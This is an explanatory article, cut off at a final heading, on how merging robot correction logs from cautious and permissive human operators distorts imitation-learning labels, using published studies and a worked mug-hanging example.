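# Pooling robot correction data from operators who intervene differently

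## What is correction data, and what differs between operators?

Many robots learn tasks such as hanging up a mug or packing a box by imitating people, and their training continues after they start work. A human operator watches one or more robots and takes control when a robot seems to be going wrong. The system records the whole run, including the stretches that the robot drove itself. Engineers then use these logs, called correction data, to train the next version of the robot's control software. When several operators supervise the same robots, their logs often go into one training set. But operators step in at different moments and do different things once they have control, so the merged set can contain contradictory instructions for nearly the same situation.

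### Imitation and its compounding errors

A policy is the learned function that maps what the robot observes (camera images, joint positions) to its next action. The simplest way to train one is behaviour cloning. Engineers record pairs of observed state s and human action a, then adjust the policy's parameters θ to maximise the average of log π_θ(a | s), the log probability that the policy gives to the recorded action, over all pairs. This objective does not depend on whether the action was good or who chose it.

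Behaviour cloning fits the policy to states that people visited, and a robot does not stay in those states for long. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) gives the example of a robot loading a dishwasher: a small inaccuracy moves it into a position that the training data never covered, where it errs more badly and may break the dishes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if a policy errs with probability ε per step in the states an expert visits, its expected number of mistakes over T steps can grow as fast as T²ε, rather than Tε. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, T²ε is ten mistakes and Tε is a tenth of a mistake. The T²ε bound is a worst case, but in some problems the growth is quadratic.

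Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), gathers human labels on the states that the robot itself reaches:

1. The expert performs the task, and behaviour cloning on those runs produces a first policy.
2. The robot runs this policy and logs the states it reaches, including the ones it reached by mistake. In some versions the expert's choice replaces the policy's at randomly chosen steps.
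3. The expert labels each logged state with the action they would have taken there.
4. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, and a new policy trains on the whole collection.
5. The cycle repeats from step 2, and at the end the engineer keeps the policy that does best on validation runs.

With enough rounds and data, the extra cost of the resulting policy over the expert grows as u·T·ε_N, where ε_N is the error of the best single policy, chosen in hindsight, on all the states visited. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small and the extra cost grows linearly with T. But u can itself grow with T when mistakes are irrecoverable, and the advantage over plain behaviour cloning then disappears. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cautions that such bounds assume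 a policy that can reach a low error at the visited states, and do not guarantee its performance on finite data.

The derivation also assumes a single expert, represented as a function from states to actions. If two experts in the pooled data label the same state differently, no policy that gives one action per state can match both, so ε_N stays above zero however many rounds the robot completes.

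DAgger is also awkward for people. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that a driver who supplies steering angles to a car that ignores them gets no feedback from the car. If control switches at random between driver and policy, the driver perceives a lag and starts to steer differently. In their variant, human-gated DAgger, the policy drives until the human judges that it has left the safe region. The human then takes full control, steers back to safety and returns control. Only the human's actions during these recoveries are added to the training set.

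Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a car that had to weave between stationary vehicles on a two-lane road. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and one road departure, and the behaviour-cloned policy had one collision and six departures. Kelly and colleagues warn that the test involved too little driving to establish statistical significance.

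The method is still in use in *SOP* (2026), which applies it to vision-language-action models, large pretrained networks that turn images and a written instruction into robot movements. *I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) compared it with collecting more demonstrations on eight manipulation tasks. A hundred additional full demonstrations raised the success rate by an average of 32.7 percentage points, while a hundred runs with corrections raised it by 68.3. These corrections came from actual interventions, though two of the eight tasks were simulations in which a motion planner, not a person, produced the corrective movements. The result shows that corrections can be worth more than extra demonstrations, but it does not show whether it matters who made them.

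### One run in the log

In the mug-hanging task from those experiments, a run starts with an autonomous segment, in which the policy controls the robot arm as it picks up the mug and carries it towards a rack. If the handle drifts out of line with the hook, the operator touches a hand-held replica of the arm, which has been moving in step with the robot. This touch is the takeover. The operator then lines up the handle, and this period of human control is the intervention. Letting go of the replica is the handback. The policy plans again from the corrected position and controls the arm for a second autonomous segment. The outcome is whether the mug is hanging on the rack when the run ends.

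At every timestep, the system of Ai and colleagues stores the observation, the command the robot executed, the action the policy proposed, and a label. The label marks the step as part of an original demonstration, an intervention, the 15 frames before a takeover, or ordinary autonomous operation. None of the four fields identifies the operator. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a different setup, in which an operator who intervenes keeps control until the run ends, so there is no return to the policy to record.

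Each part of such a run offers a learner something different:

- The autonomous segment carries tacit approval. Korkmaz and Bıyık reason that an operator who could have taken over, and chose not to, found the robot's actions good enough. The approval is loose. Zhai and colleagues found that autonomous stretches also contain idling and errors that the policy goes on to repair, and they cut these parts out before training.
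- The last moments before a takeover probably contain the mistake. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, give zero weight to the 15 robot actions before each takeover, because their operator needed about two seconds to react.
- The takeover is a verdict on the state the robot has reached. A method named RLIF, which *Training in Deployment* (2026) lists among its relatives, uses that verdict as a reward signal for reinforcement learning, that is, learning by trial and reward. Kelly and colleagues instead record how far an ensemble of networks disagrees at each takeover, and average the last quarter of those readings into a safety limit. A more nervous driver would presumably have produced a lower limit.
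- The intervention supplies what behaviour cloning needs, a human action for each state. Liu and colleagues value these samples so highly that they raise their share to half of the training distribution.
- The handback marks a state that the operator considers safe enough for the policy.
- The outcome shows whether human and robot together completed the task. In Liu and colleagues' experiments the operator rescued every run, so every log ended in success, and success alone could not separate the robot's good actions from its bad ones.

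The value of the intervention is less settled than its place in this list suggests. Expert Intervention Learning, as summarised in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), counts the period from shortly before the takeover to shortly before the handback as "bad states" and trains the policy to avoid them. Both treatments can be right, because a person who backs a gripper out of a tight corner is acting correctly in a place the robot should never have reached.

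### When to step in, and what to do then

An intervention involves two decisions, and a short formula keeps them apart. Kelly and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both write it in essentially this form:

executed behaviour = g × human policy + (1 − g) × robot policy

The gate g represents when to intervene. It equals 1 while the operator has control and 0 while the robot's policy does, so the formula switches between their commands and never blends them. The human policy, or correction policy, represents what the operator does once in control.

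In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) make g the probability that the operator steps in. If g is 0.2 in some situation, the operator steps in one time in five. They let g depend on the recent history of the run as well as the present state, since the people they observed tended to step in after progress had stalled.

Different parties can make the two decisions. In Zhai and colleagues' system, a floor operator walks among twelve robots and presses a key when one needs help, and a second person in a virtual-reality headset corrects it. In Ai and colleagues' simulated tasks, a human chose when to intervene and the motion planner supplied the movements.

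Usually, though, one person makes both decisions, and then they interact. Korkmaz and Bıyık model the gate as follows:

probability of takeover = Φ(value of the operator's own action − expected value of the robot's action − c)

Value here means the total future reward an action leads to, and c is the effort of stepping in. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. In their example, a robot arm moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter. Most people would grab the controls if the jar were glass, but fewer would if it were plastic, because the worst result is milder. c works as a threshold, since a larger c makes the operator wait for a larger expected gain before stepping in.

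But the first term also affects when an operator steps in. An operator who steers badly gains less by taking over, so in this model they will do it later than a better operator with the same c. The robot's expected action is only the operator's belief about what the robot will do, so an operator who underestimates the robot will take over sooner. We therefore can't tell from the timing of a takeover alone why the operator chose that moment.

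### Threshold, skill and preferred solution

If each operator has their own g and their own correction policy, people can differ in three ways that matter for training.

The takeover threshold, which is part of g, is the level of perceived risk or lack of progress at which an operator takes control. With the mug, a cautious operator takes over as soon as the handle begins to drift, while a permissive operator waits until it is about to hit the hook. Both may then hang the mug equally well. Neither term rates the operator's skill. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) found that novices stepped in earliest in a simulated tunnel-exploration study with 27 people.

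Skill is how well the correction policy performs the task. Suppose two operators take over at the same moment. One slows down, lifts the mug clear of the hook and lowers it once. The other knocks the rack and needs three attempts, all of which are logged as human corrections. Zhai and colleagues describe habits like the first operator's in a test-tube task, where a good operator slows down for the insertion and raises the gripper for clearance. They report that learning such patterns often takes weeks or months.

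The preferred solution is also part of the correction policy, but it is unrelated to quality. For example, two equally able operators may take over at the same moment, one grasping the mug from the left and the other from the right. Both grasps work, and the log now holds multimodal labels, meaning several different actions for the same or nearly the same state, each of which may be valid. Teegavarapu and colleagues found human corrections that differed from what the fully trained policy would have done, although both had high success rates. They attribute the difference mainly to different ways of solving the task, such as grasping from the left or the right.

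An engineer should discard or discount clumsy corrections, but should keep both left-side and right-side grasps, because deleting either would remove correct answers. Differences in the threshold for intervening change which states receive a human label and which robot actions are treated as approved.

Experiments with a single operator cannot separate these differences. Liu and colleagues used one operator per task and acknowledge that their results may reflect that person's skill, familiarity with the system and risk tolerance. The two-second reaction time their weighting uses was also measured on their own operator.

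### Why fleets pool their data

A small laboratory could avoid differences between operators by using one well-trained person, but a company with hundreds of robots cannot. Robohub's *Interactive fleet learning* (2023) describes companies whose robots fall back on remote operators over the internet when the policy becomes unreliable, with perhaps ten or more robots to each human. All the robots share one policy, so a correction on one can help the others, provided the company pools corrections in a common training set. The formal model behind Fleet-DAgger, a family of methods for allocating operators to robots, assumes that all the humans share one control policy too, so it excludes operator differences by definition.

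Separate training sets for each operator would also be small, because interventions make up a small part of most deployment logs. Operators intervene less as the robot improves. In Ai and colleagues' experiments, the time under human control per run fell by 72% over four rounds of retraining. Any one operator may encounter a rare failure only once or twice.

Recent systems therefore pool data across robots. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) trains one policy on the autonomous runs and interventions of 16 two-armed robots across eight tasks, and reports an average success rate of 95%. In *SOP*, the robots stream both kinds of data into a shared store. The system samples training examples from it without regard to operator, giving every task equal weight and setting the mix of new and old data by recent training error.

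## How much do real operators differ in when and how well they intervene?

*SOP* samples its shared store without regard to operator, which does no harm if operators behave much alike. Testing this requires showing several people the same robot behaviour, which few experiments do. If the behaviour differs, one person may take over later than another simply because their robot went wrong later.

### Different people watching the same runs

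In their tunnel study, Jiang and colleagues played recordings of a robot exploring four tunnels, so every participant saw identical behaviour until they stepped in. Participants could step in once per tunnel by placing a waypoint (a point on the map for the robot to drive to), and the simulation then stopped. The researchers measured timing relative to the moment when the robot had been stuck for ten seconds at a planned failure. The 11 novices tended to step in earlier than the 11 intermediate and 5 experienced operators, who gave the robot more time to free itself. The difference from each group was statistically significant.

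Experience explains only a small part of the spread, though. By the sums of squares in their analysis, expertise accounts for about 7% of the variation in takeover times and the choice of tunnel for about 30%. The remaining 60% or so includes both lasting differences between people of similar experience and each person's inconsistency from one tunnel to the next. Each participant supplied four takeover times, which could in principle help to separate the two, but Jiang and colleagues compare only the expertise groups. Their significance test also appears to treat the 108 takeovers from 27 people as independent, which makes the gap between groups look more certain than it is.

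The novices' interventions were also less useful. Jiang and colleagues ran the simulation forward from each waypoint and measured how much tunnel the robot went on to explore. After novices intervened, the area explored did not differ significantly from what the robot covered alone, while intermediate and experienced operators improved on it. Experienced operators pointed the robot away from the trap. Novices and intermediates often pointed it the wrong way, in one case into the narrow tunnel that caused the trouble. Only 19 participants rated their confidence, but the novices' rating was 7.0 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for experienced operators and 4.2 for intermediates, so an engineer could not have used confidence to decide whose corrections to keep.

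In one of the four tunnels, the robot did better alone than with help from any group. It had no serious difficulty until late in the run, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one. Few participants noticed that mistake. A takeover therefore does not prove that the robot needed help.

In this study, the more cautious novices also made poorer corrections, but this finding may not extend to other operators or robots. An experienced operator who knows that a robot rarely recovers from a certain position has good reason to step in early.

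Korkmaz and Bıyık let 10 participants intervene as often as they liked while a physical robot arm tried to fit a block through a hole. The intervention rate stayed at around 30–40% throughout. They report the rate for the whole group, so it doesn't show whether the participants intervened about equally often or whether some were very cautious and others very permissive.

### What sets off a takeover

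Teegavarapu and colleagues studied what the robot was doing before people intervened. Eight participants who were familiar with controlling robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm on three manipulation tasks. This produced 24 training runs, with about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 recorded steps. The robot learned by reinforcement learning while the participants watched two camera views and took over with a 3D mouse.

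To judge each moment, Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a separate reference policy for every task, along with a value function V\*, which estimates how close a state is to success. The reward comes only at the end and shrinks by 1% for each step of delay, so V\* is roughly 0.99^d, where d is the number of steps the best policy would still need. It is near 1 at the goal and falls as the number of remaining steps grows.

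A common assumption in simulated operators is that people react to a bad action. If that were right, the robot's actions would look worse at the states where people intervened than elsewhere. They did not: the value of the robot's action, as a fraction of the value of the reference policy's action, was nearly the same in both kinds of state. What differed was the change in value over the preceding k steps:

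progress = V\*(state now) − V\*(state k steps ago)

In the resulting timing model, the operator intervenes with one probability if progress is below a threshold δ and with another otherwise. The best fit had k = 9 and δ = −0.158. Because the threshold is negative, a robot that stands still does not cross it. The value has to drop within nine steps, for example from 0.60 to 0.44, which means the robot has gone from about 50 steps away from success to about 80. The fitted rule therefore mainly detects setbacks, although Teegavarapu and colleagues describe takeovers as following stalled progress, and their example runs show takeovers after plateaus as well as after drops.

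They then tested how well three models predicted interventions in held-out data:

| Model of when people intervene | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Recent progress | 0.175 | 0.606 |
| Quality of the robot's current action | 0.114 | 0.449 |
| Random, at the human rate | 0.084 | 0.084 |

Precision is the share of the model's alarms that coincided with a real intervention, and recall is the share of real interventions that the model caught. The progress model is about twice as precise as chance and catches three-fifths of the interventions, so recent history contains information that the current action lacks. But more than four in five of its alarms are false, so in most cases something other than nine steps of progress determines whether an operator intervenes.

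Differences in caution between people could account for some of the model's prediction error. Teegavarapu and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to all participants and tasks because they wanted a general stand-in for a human. If one person steps in after a drop of 0.05 and another waits for a drop of 0.30, the model assigns both a threshold of 0.158, and the difference between them becomes prediction error. Progress was lower before takeovers than elsewhere for all eight participants, but nobody estimated their individual thresholds.

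The timing result is tentative for two reasons. The protocol had participants step in when they judged the robot to be failing or making "insufficient progress", so the finding may partly reflect this instruction. Teegavarapu and colleagues also say that they chose k and δ on held-out data and ran the prediction test on held-out data, but they don't make clear whether these were different sets. If they were the same, the progress model had an advantage in the test.

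In a separate check, the model replaced the human, and six learning methods ranked in the same order of success as they did with four real participants. That makes the model a reasonable substitute for an average operator in simulation, though not necessarily a good description of any particular one. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their own takeover formula, which uses only the current state, misses people who wait to see whether a failure will be recoverable.

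### How good the corrections were

The same data give three measures of quality. For a single action, Teegavarapu and colleagues define

suboptimality = steps to the goal after this action ÷ steps to the goal after the best action

A perfect action scores 1. Human demonstrations averaged 1.91 and interventions averaged 3.16, and every participant's interventions scored worse than their demonstrations. Because each score is a ratio, a ten-step detour scores 3 when the goal is five steps away but only 1.1 when it is a hundred steps away. A few mistakes close to the goal can therefore raise the average considerably.

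An intervention's score is the reduction in remaining steps divided by the number of steps the human took. An intervention that lasts ten steps and brings the robot four steps closer to the goal scores 0.4, and an expert would score about 1. In the data, 83.0% of interventions scored below 1, and 30.1% scored below zero, meaning that the robot ended further from success than it was at the takeover. A necessary retreat, such as backing the gripper out of a corner, should not count against the operator, because the best policy would have to make it too and V\* already includes those steps.

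Finally, they compare the human's action with the robot's own action in the same state. The human's action had the higher value in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant, so for some it was better barely more than half the time. This range is the closest these data come to a measured difference in skill. But each participant was training their own robot, and a robot that has learned more is harder to improve on, so a low percentage can reflect a less skilled operator or a more capable robot.

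All three measures also depend on a learned value function, V\*, which is least reliable in states the reference policy seldom visited. V\* may therefore undervalue a good solution that the policy never uses, and some of the apparent clumsiness could come from operators preferring such a solution. Operators also have to start from whatever awkward position the robot has reached, while demonstrators start from a tidy one, so the scores do not show that people would correct worse than they demonstrate from the same position. The scores are still a reason not to treat every recorded correction as expert behaviour. Q-OIL, the learning algorithm from the same work, uses corrections as hints for exploration.

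### Three operators, each with their own robot

Ai and colleagues studied three people from their laboratory, two with experience of remote control and one novice, on the physical mug-hanging task. After each person had done about 25 practice runs, the researchers told all three to step in when failure seemed likely and hand back control once the robot could continue. Each operator started with the same policy and collected three rounds of 25 runs. After each round, the researchers retrained the policy only on that operator's corrections.

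The published measure is cumulative intervention share, which is the total time under human control up to a given round divided by the total running time up to that round. Because it includes earlier rounds, it changes more slowly than the operator's current behaviour. The last column below is a rough calculation of the non-cumulative share for rounds two and three, assuming every round had the same total running time.

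| Operator | Share in round 1 | Cumulative share after round 3 | Implied average, rounds 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.1% | 11.8% | about 10% |
| B | 34.6% | 19.9% | about 13% |
| C | 16.4% | 14.7% | about 14% |

In round one, when all three operators faced the same policy, operator B held control for about twice as much of the time as the others. By the later rounds, B was probably level with C. A label of "cautious" given to B after the first 25 runs would therefore have had little basis 50 runs later.

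Intervention share is the product of how often an operator takes over and how long they keep control each time, so even the round-one gap does not measure caution. In a 60-second run, an operator who steps in twice and fixes each problem in five seconds has a share of 17%, and so does one who steps in once and fumbles for ten seconds. A low takeover threshold makes interventions more frequent, while poor skill or reluctance to hand back control makes them longer.

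Operators are even harder to compare after round one, because each was supervising a policy trained on their own corrections. A falling intervention share can mean that the operator taught the robot well, got quicker at the controls or became more willing to let it run. Ai and colleagues also excluded failed attempts from the dataset, and these are the runs most likely to show a late takeover or a botched correction.

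The study supports its claim that people with different amounts of experience can all run the correction process and see their workload fall. By the third round, 40–55% of each operator's runs needed no takeover. But the study never pooled the three operators' corrections into one training set, so it doesn't show whether a policy trained on all 225 runs would do better or worse than the three separate ones.

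### Takeover times in automated driving

Research on automated cars covers many more people and takeovers, but most of it measures something else. The review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) cites an analysis of 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers, in which mean takeover time ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds across manufacturers. In a simulator experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, described in Claims Journal (2017), drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control when the car asked them to in non-urgent situations.

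None of these figures shows how much safety drivers differ in caution. Reaction times after a takeover request measure how fast a driver responds, and a driver who lets the car go further before stepping in can still respond in under a second. A driver's threshold for taking over matters only when there is no request. According to DEKRA's *Many causes for disengagement from highly automated driving*, takeovers without a warning apparently make up the vast majority in real traffic, while research concentrates on takeovers with one. The differences between manufacturers may also come from their cars and test routes as much as from their drivers.

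Ansar and Farooq (2024), in *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality*, recorded 304 takeovers from 104 people, some demanded by the system and others chosen by the driver. Drivers who had handled takeovers before and knew automated vehicles were less likely to respond dangerously slowly. Familiarity also reduced reported mental effort, but only for the takeovers that drivers chose.

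That last result is hard to reconcile with the tunnel study. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's formula, people take over sooner when stepping in takes less effort, so familiarity should produce earlier takeovers. But the experienced tunnel operators took over later. Perhaps experience both makes it easier to step in and teaches people how often the robot recovers by itself, and the balance between these effects depends on the robot.

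Some of the differences that look like personal style may also come from the interface. *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy* (2021) compared an ordinary handover with one in which the driver at first takes only half the control of the vehicle. In ordinary traffic situations, the shared version reduced the differences between individual drivers.

### Change within one operator

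The same operator can take over differently from one session to the next, so a log that covers only a short period isn't enough to tell whether a takeover pattern is stable or temporary.

Practice is the most obvious reason an operator's interventions change. One novice in the tunnel study said after the first tunnel that they could have stepped in sooner, and after the second that they had acted as soon as they saw continued difficulty. Their threshold for intervening seems to have changed within a single sitting. Performance can also get worse. In *Investigation of Multiple Resource Theory Design Principles on Robot Teleoperation* (2021), one participant's median time to enter a correct command sequence during a secondary task nearly doubled between two runs, from 5.46 to 10.28 seconds. Most participants also differed significantly from one another on this measure. The task resembled typing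 and did not involve taking over from the robot, so the doubling shows only that one person's performance can vary a great deal.

Operators' trust in a robot should change as the robot improves, but they may not become more lenient. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) reports that people corrected a competent robot earlier than a less competent one (13.6 against 14.8 on the study's time scale, when the robot's movements made its goal easy to read) and for smaller departures from the task objective. If a fleet's operators respond in the same way, they will become stricter as each round of retraining improves the policy, and the corrections one person makes in January and June will follow different standards.

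Neither Teegavarapu and colleagues nor Ai and colleagues report measuring fatigue, so its effect is harder to assess. Evidence on divided attention is a partial substitute. Ansar and Farooq found that doing other tasks made drivers slower to respond when the system demanded a takeover, and made the takeovers they chose to make more mentally demanding. Someone watching ten robots is in a similar position whenever two need help at once, and may look permissive in the log because they were busy.

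A better test of whether caution is a stable trait would show the same people pre-recorded tunnels on several days and check whether those who stepped in early the first time did so again. Participants might remember where the robot fails, so later sessions would need new tunnels of similar difficulty. Until someone runs such a test, a log should store the session and policy version with the operator's name, because an engineer who has only the name would have to assume that the operator never changed.

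## What happens to the training labels when cautious and permissive operators are merged?

Merging logs causes problems even when each operator's behavior stays the same over time. In the invented example below, two operators have equal skill and fixed thresholds, and differ only in when they take over.

### A constructed example

A robot carries a mug towards a hook, and the handle drifts out of line. Risk runs from 0 (no danger) to 1 (certain collision). The robot can move forward (+1) or back away (−1), and its current policy always moves forward. The cautious operator takes over when risk reaches 0.3, and the permissive operator at 0.7. In states between these two levels, the permissive operator accepts the robot's behaviour but the cautious one doesn't. To keep the arithmetic simple, the policy treats all these states as one.

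Each operator watches the robot approach the band 100 times:

- The cautious operator takes over every time and needs ten steps to back the mug out. This adds 1,000 human steps with the label −1.
- The permissive operator lets the robot continue for 20 steps each time. This adds 2,000 robot steps with the label +1. If risk reaches 0.7, the operator takes over and lifts the mug straight up, so these corrections never pass through the band.

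Suppose an engineer trains on every step equally, using squared error and a policy that outputs one action per state. The policy then learns the average label:

learned action = (2,000 − 1,000) ÷ (2,000 + 1,000) = +0.33

The robot now moves forward at a third of its usual speed, which neither operator wanted. The average squared error in the band is 0.89, and more data in the same proportions will not reduce it. A policy that can represent several actions would avoid this compromise, but it would still go forward two times in three, because forward steps are twice as common.

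If the engineer trains only on human steps, as HG-DAgger does, the merged label in the band is −1. The permissive operator watched the robot there just as often as the cautious one, but has no influence on the label because accepting the robot's behaviour produces no human label.

The engineer could also use both kinds of step and give them equal total influence. Suppose the two operators' complete logs contain 2,000 human steps and 18,000 robot steps. Each human step then has to count nine times:

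learned action = (2,000 − 9 × 1,000) ÷ (2,000 + 9 × 1,000) = −0.64

The same recordings can therefore produce a robot that creeps forward, backs away at full speed, or backs away at about two-thirds speed, depending only on the weights.

### Why waiting produces more data

Both operators saw 100 approaches, but the permissive one left twice as many steps in the band. That number of steps depends on how long the robot stays there. If the robot had hesitated and taken 40 steps to cross, the plain average would have been +0.6 instead of +0.33. Hesitation would therefore make approval for going forward look stronger. This matters in practice because Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tend to step in after the robot has lost progress, so some of the steps counted as accepted may come from the period that made the operator intervene.

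The engineer could give each approach the same total weight, however many steps it contains, so that the permissive operator's labels no longer count for more. But the two labels would still contradict each other, and their average would be zero, so the robot would stop in front of the hook.

### What an early takeover hides

Suppose that in 60 of the permissive operator's 100 approaches, the handle lines up without help and the mug goes onto the hook. In the other 40, risk reaches 0.7 and the operator takes over. If the cautious operator's approaches were similar, about 60 of their 100 takeovers were unnecessary. We can't tell this from the cautious operator's log alone, because it would show the same 100 takeovers, each followed by a success, even if the robot had been about to fail every time.

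An early takeover ends the robot's attempt before its outcome is known. Statisticians call this censoring. A patient's result in a medical trial is censored in the same way if the patient leaves before anyone knows how the illness ends. The permissive operator's log is also censored, but only beyond 0.7.

Merging the logs can fill part of this gap because the permissive operator's runs record what happens when the robot carries on. The estimate of 60 unnecessary takeovers is valid only if both operators supervise the same policy on similar tasks. If the cautious operator works the shift with the heavier mugs, the robot, left alone, might have failed far more often than it did in the permissive operator's runs.

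Even a reliable estimate wouldn't show which operator was right. In the example, each late recovery takes 25 steps, so the permissive operator's 40 interventions take 1,000 human steps in total, the same as the cautious operator's 100 short ones. But if one late recovery in ten fails, the permissive operator breaks four mugs per hundred approaches. Whether that is acceptable depends on the price of a mug, which the training labels don't include.

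### Recoveries from deeper trouble

Above 0.7, every human label comes from the permissive operator. A policy trained only on the cautious operator's data would have no examples to follow if it reached that range, and small imitation errors compound where there are no examples. Discarding the permissive operator's log would remove the contradiction in the band, but also the only examples of recovery from serious trouble.

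A training set made up mostly of recoveries can also make a robot's movements jerky. In *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020), a human driver supervised a small robot car as it learned a right turn. HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions after 223 human-controlled steps, compared with 311 for the paper's own method. But the HG-DAgger car weaved from side to side, with a steering jerkiness of 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for the paper's method and 0.0114 for the human driver. Spencer and colleagues attribute the weaving to a dataset dominated by abrupt recoveries. Fleets with permissive operators could face the same problem, since late takeovers usually require sharper corrections.

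### Giving human steps more weight

The balancing rule in the constructed example is Intervention Weighted Regression, which Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*. Each training batch contains equal numbers of human and robot steps, which gives every human step a weight of

number of robot steps ÷ number of human steps

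Mandlekar and colleagues reasoned that people take over near bottlenecks, such as fitting a coffee pod into its holder, where only a precise sequence of actions works. Giving the human steps extra weight in training teaches the policy how to get through these bottlenecks. The robot's own steps keep the retrained policy close to the old one, so it doesn't start making new kinds of mistakes.

They tested the rule on interventions that people made with a smartphone while watching a simulated robot arm. The arm had to thread a rod through a ring or load a coffee machine:

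| Training data added to the initial demonstrations | Threading, one operator | Coffee machine, three operators |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| More full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| Human steps only (HG-DAgger) | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| Human and robot steps, unweighted | 74.7% | not reported |
| Human and robot steps, balanced | 87.3% | 87.5% |

These success rates come from the best saved version of each policy, so they somewhat overstate every method's performance. Better data doesn't explain the advantage of balancing, because Mandlekar and colleagues' rule still reached 85.6% on the coffee data collected for HG-DAgger, compared with HG-DAgger's 69.6%. However, each of the three coffee operators trained a separate policy, and the last column averages the results. Mandlekar and colleagues suggest that the method would suit crowdsourced data from many operators, but leave testing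 this to future work.

Both cautious and permissive operators weaken the assumption that interventions mark bottlenecks. A cautious operator takes over before the bottleneck, so the extra weight also goes to steps the robot could have managed. A permissive operator lets the robot fumble at the bottleneck for a while, and those failed attempts remain among the robot steps, which the policy also learns to imitate.

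In a merged log there is a further difficulty, because the weight depends on the whole log while the contradiction occurs in one small part of it. Suppose the band and the 2,000 human steps stay the same, and only the number of uneventful robot steps elsewhere changes:

| Robot steps in the whole log | Weight of each human step | Learned action in the band |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 18,000 | 9 | −0.64 |
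| 38,000 | 19 | −0.81 |

The robot backs away more firmly from the hook because it has spent more time driving safely elsewhere. The same would happen as a robot improves, since interventions become rarer and each one receives more weight.

Slow handbacks have the opposite effect. If the cautious operator keeps control for 30 extra steps after each correction, the log gains 3,000 human steps in easy states. The weight falls from 9 to 3.6, and the answer in the band moves from −0.64 to −0.29. *AutoIntervene* (2026) describes this dilution in experiments on seven tasks. Operators who chose when to hand back control sometimes continued into states that the policy already handled. Average success after retraining was higher with a system that returned control automatically once the robot was back in familiar states.

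### Discounting the steps before a takeover

Intervention Weighted Regression imitates the robot's mistakes along with its successes. Liu and colleagues designed Sirius to remove the mistakes. It weights each step's term in the behaviour-cloning objective, giving zero weight to the 15 steps before a takeover and enough weight to interventions that they make up half the training distribution. In 2022, Liu and colleagues reported improvements over the best earlier methods of 8% in simulation and 27% on real robots, across four tasks.

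In the constructed example, this rule removes 600 of the permissive operator's 2,000 steps from the band, because 40 of the 100 approaches ended in a takeover. If the log contains no original demonstrations, each human step then needs a weight of about 8, and the learned action is −0.70. That is slightly closer to the cautious operator's choice than the −0.64 from balancing alone.

A fixed window relies on the mistake always happening about the same time before the takeover. Suppose the robot grips the mug badly. The cautious operator takes over ten steps later, when risk reaches 0.3, and the permissive operator takes over 30 steps after the bad grip, when risk reaches 0.7. A 15-step window works tolerably for the cautious operator, because it covers the bad grip, though it also discards five good steps from before it. For the permissive operator, the window starts 15 steps after the bad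 grip, so the grip stays in the training set as accepted behaviour.

Lengthening the window to 30 steps would include the grip in the permissive operator's runs, but it would also discard 20 good steps before each of the cautious operator's takeovers, or 2,000 over 100 approaches. Even the shorter window discards good enough behaviour when the robot would have hung the mug without help, which comes to 900 robot steps over 60 unnecessary takeovers.

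Spencer and colleagues also chose a window of 15 steps, but they based it on how far ahead their car's planner looks, roughly three metres, which they considered more important than the driver's reaction time. Neither their window nor the one in Sirius adjusts for the operator's risk tolerance, which can shift the takeover by many more steps than reaction time does.

Their method, Expert Intervention Learning, uses the window more actively than Sirius. It learns a cost Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and the policy picks the action with the lowest cost. The training data impose three kinds of constraint, where B is a fixed dividing line:

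- Robot steps more than 15 steps before a takeover were good enough, so Q(s, a) ≤ B.
- The last 15 robot steps were bad, so Q(s, a) > B.
- At each human step, the human's action should cost less than any other action.

The method therefore imitates every human step, although *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* later summarizes it as treating most of the intervention as something to avoid. An optional setting marks the start of the intervention as a bad state, but Spencer and colleagues found this unnecessary with a skilled driver.

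Their model assumes that the expert defends a single "good enough" region, but two operators have two regions. In the band where only the cautious operator intervenes, that operator's data require backing away to have a lower cost than going forward, while the steps the permissive operator accepted require going forward to have a cost of at most B. Both constraints can hold at once, so the policy satisfies both and backs away instead of averaging the two operators' behaviour. The permissive operator's approval therefore has no effect on what the robot does in this band.

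The labels conflict just below 0.3, where the robot's last 15 steps before a cautious takeover count as bad, but the permissive operator lets the robot perform the same steps. Spencer and colleagues train with the penalties max(0, Q − B) for good steps and max(0, B − Q) for bad ones. Both penalties are zero when Q equals B, so contradictory data can push the cost Q onto the dividing line B, where the method no longer separates good behaviour from bad.

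Spencer and colleagues suggest learning from several experts with different thresholds as future work. The journal version, *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), adds an experiment with inconsistent and suboptimal experts but still leaves differences between experts to future work.

### Treating a takeover as a penalty

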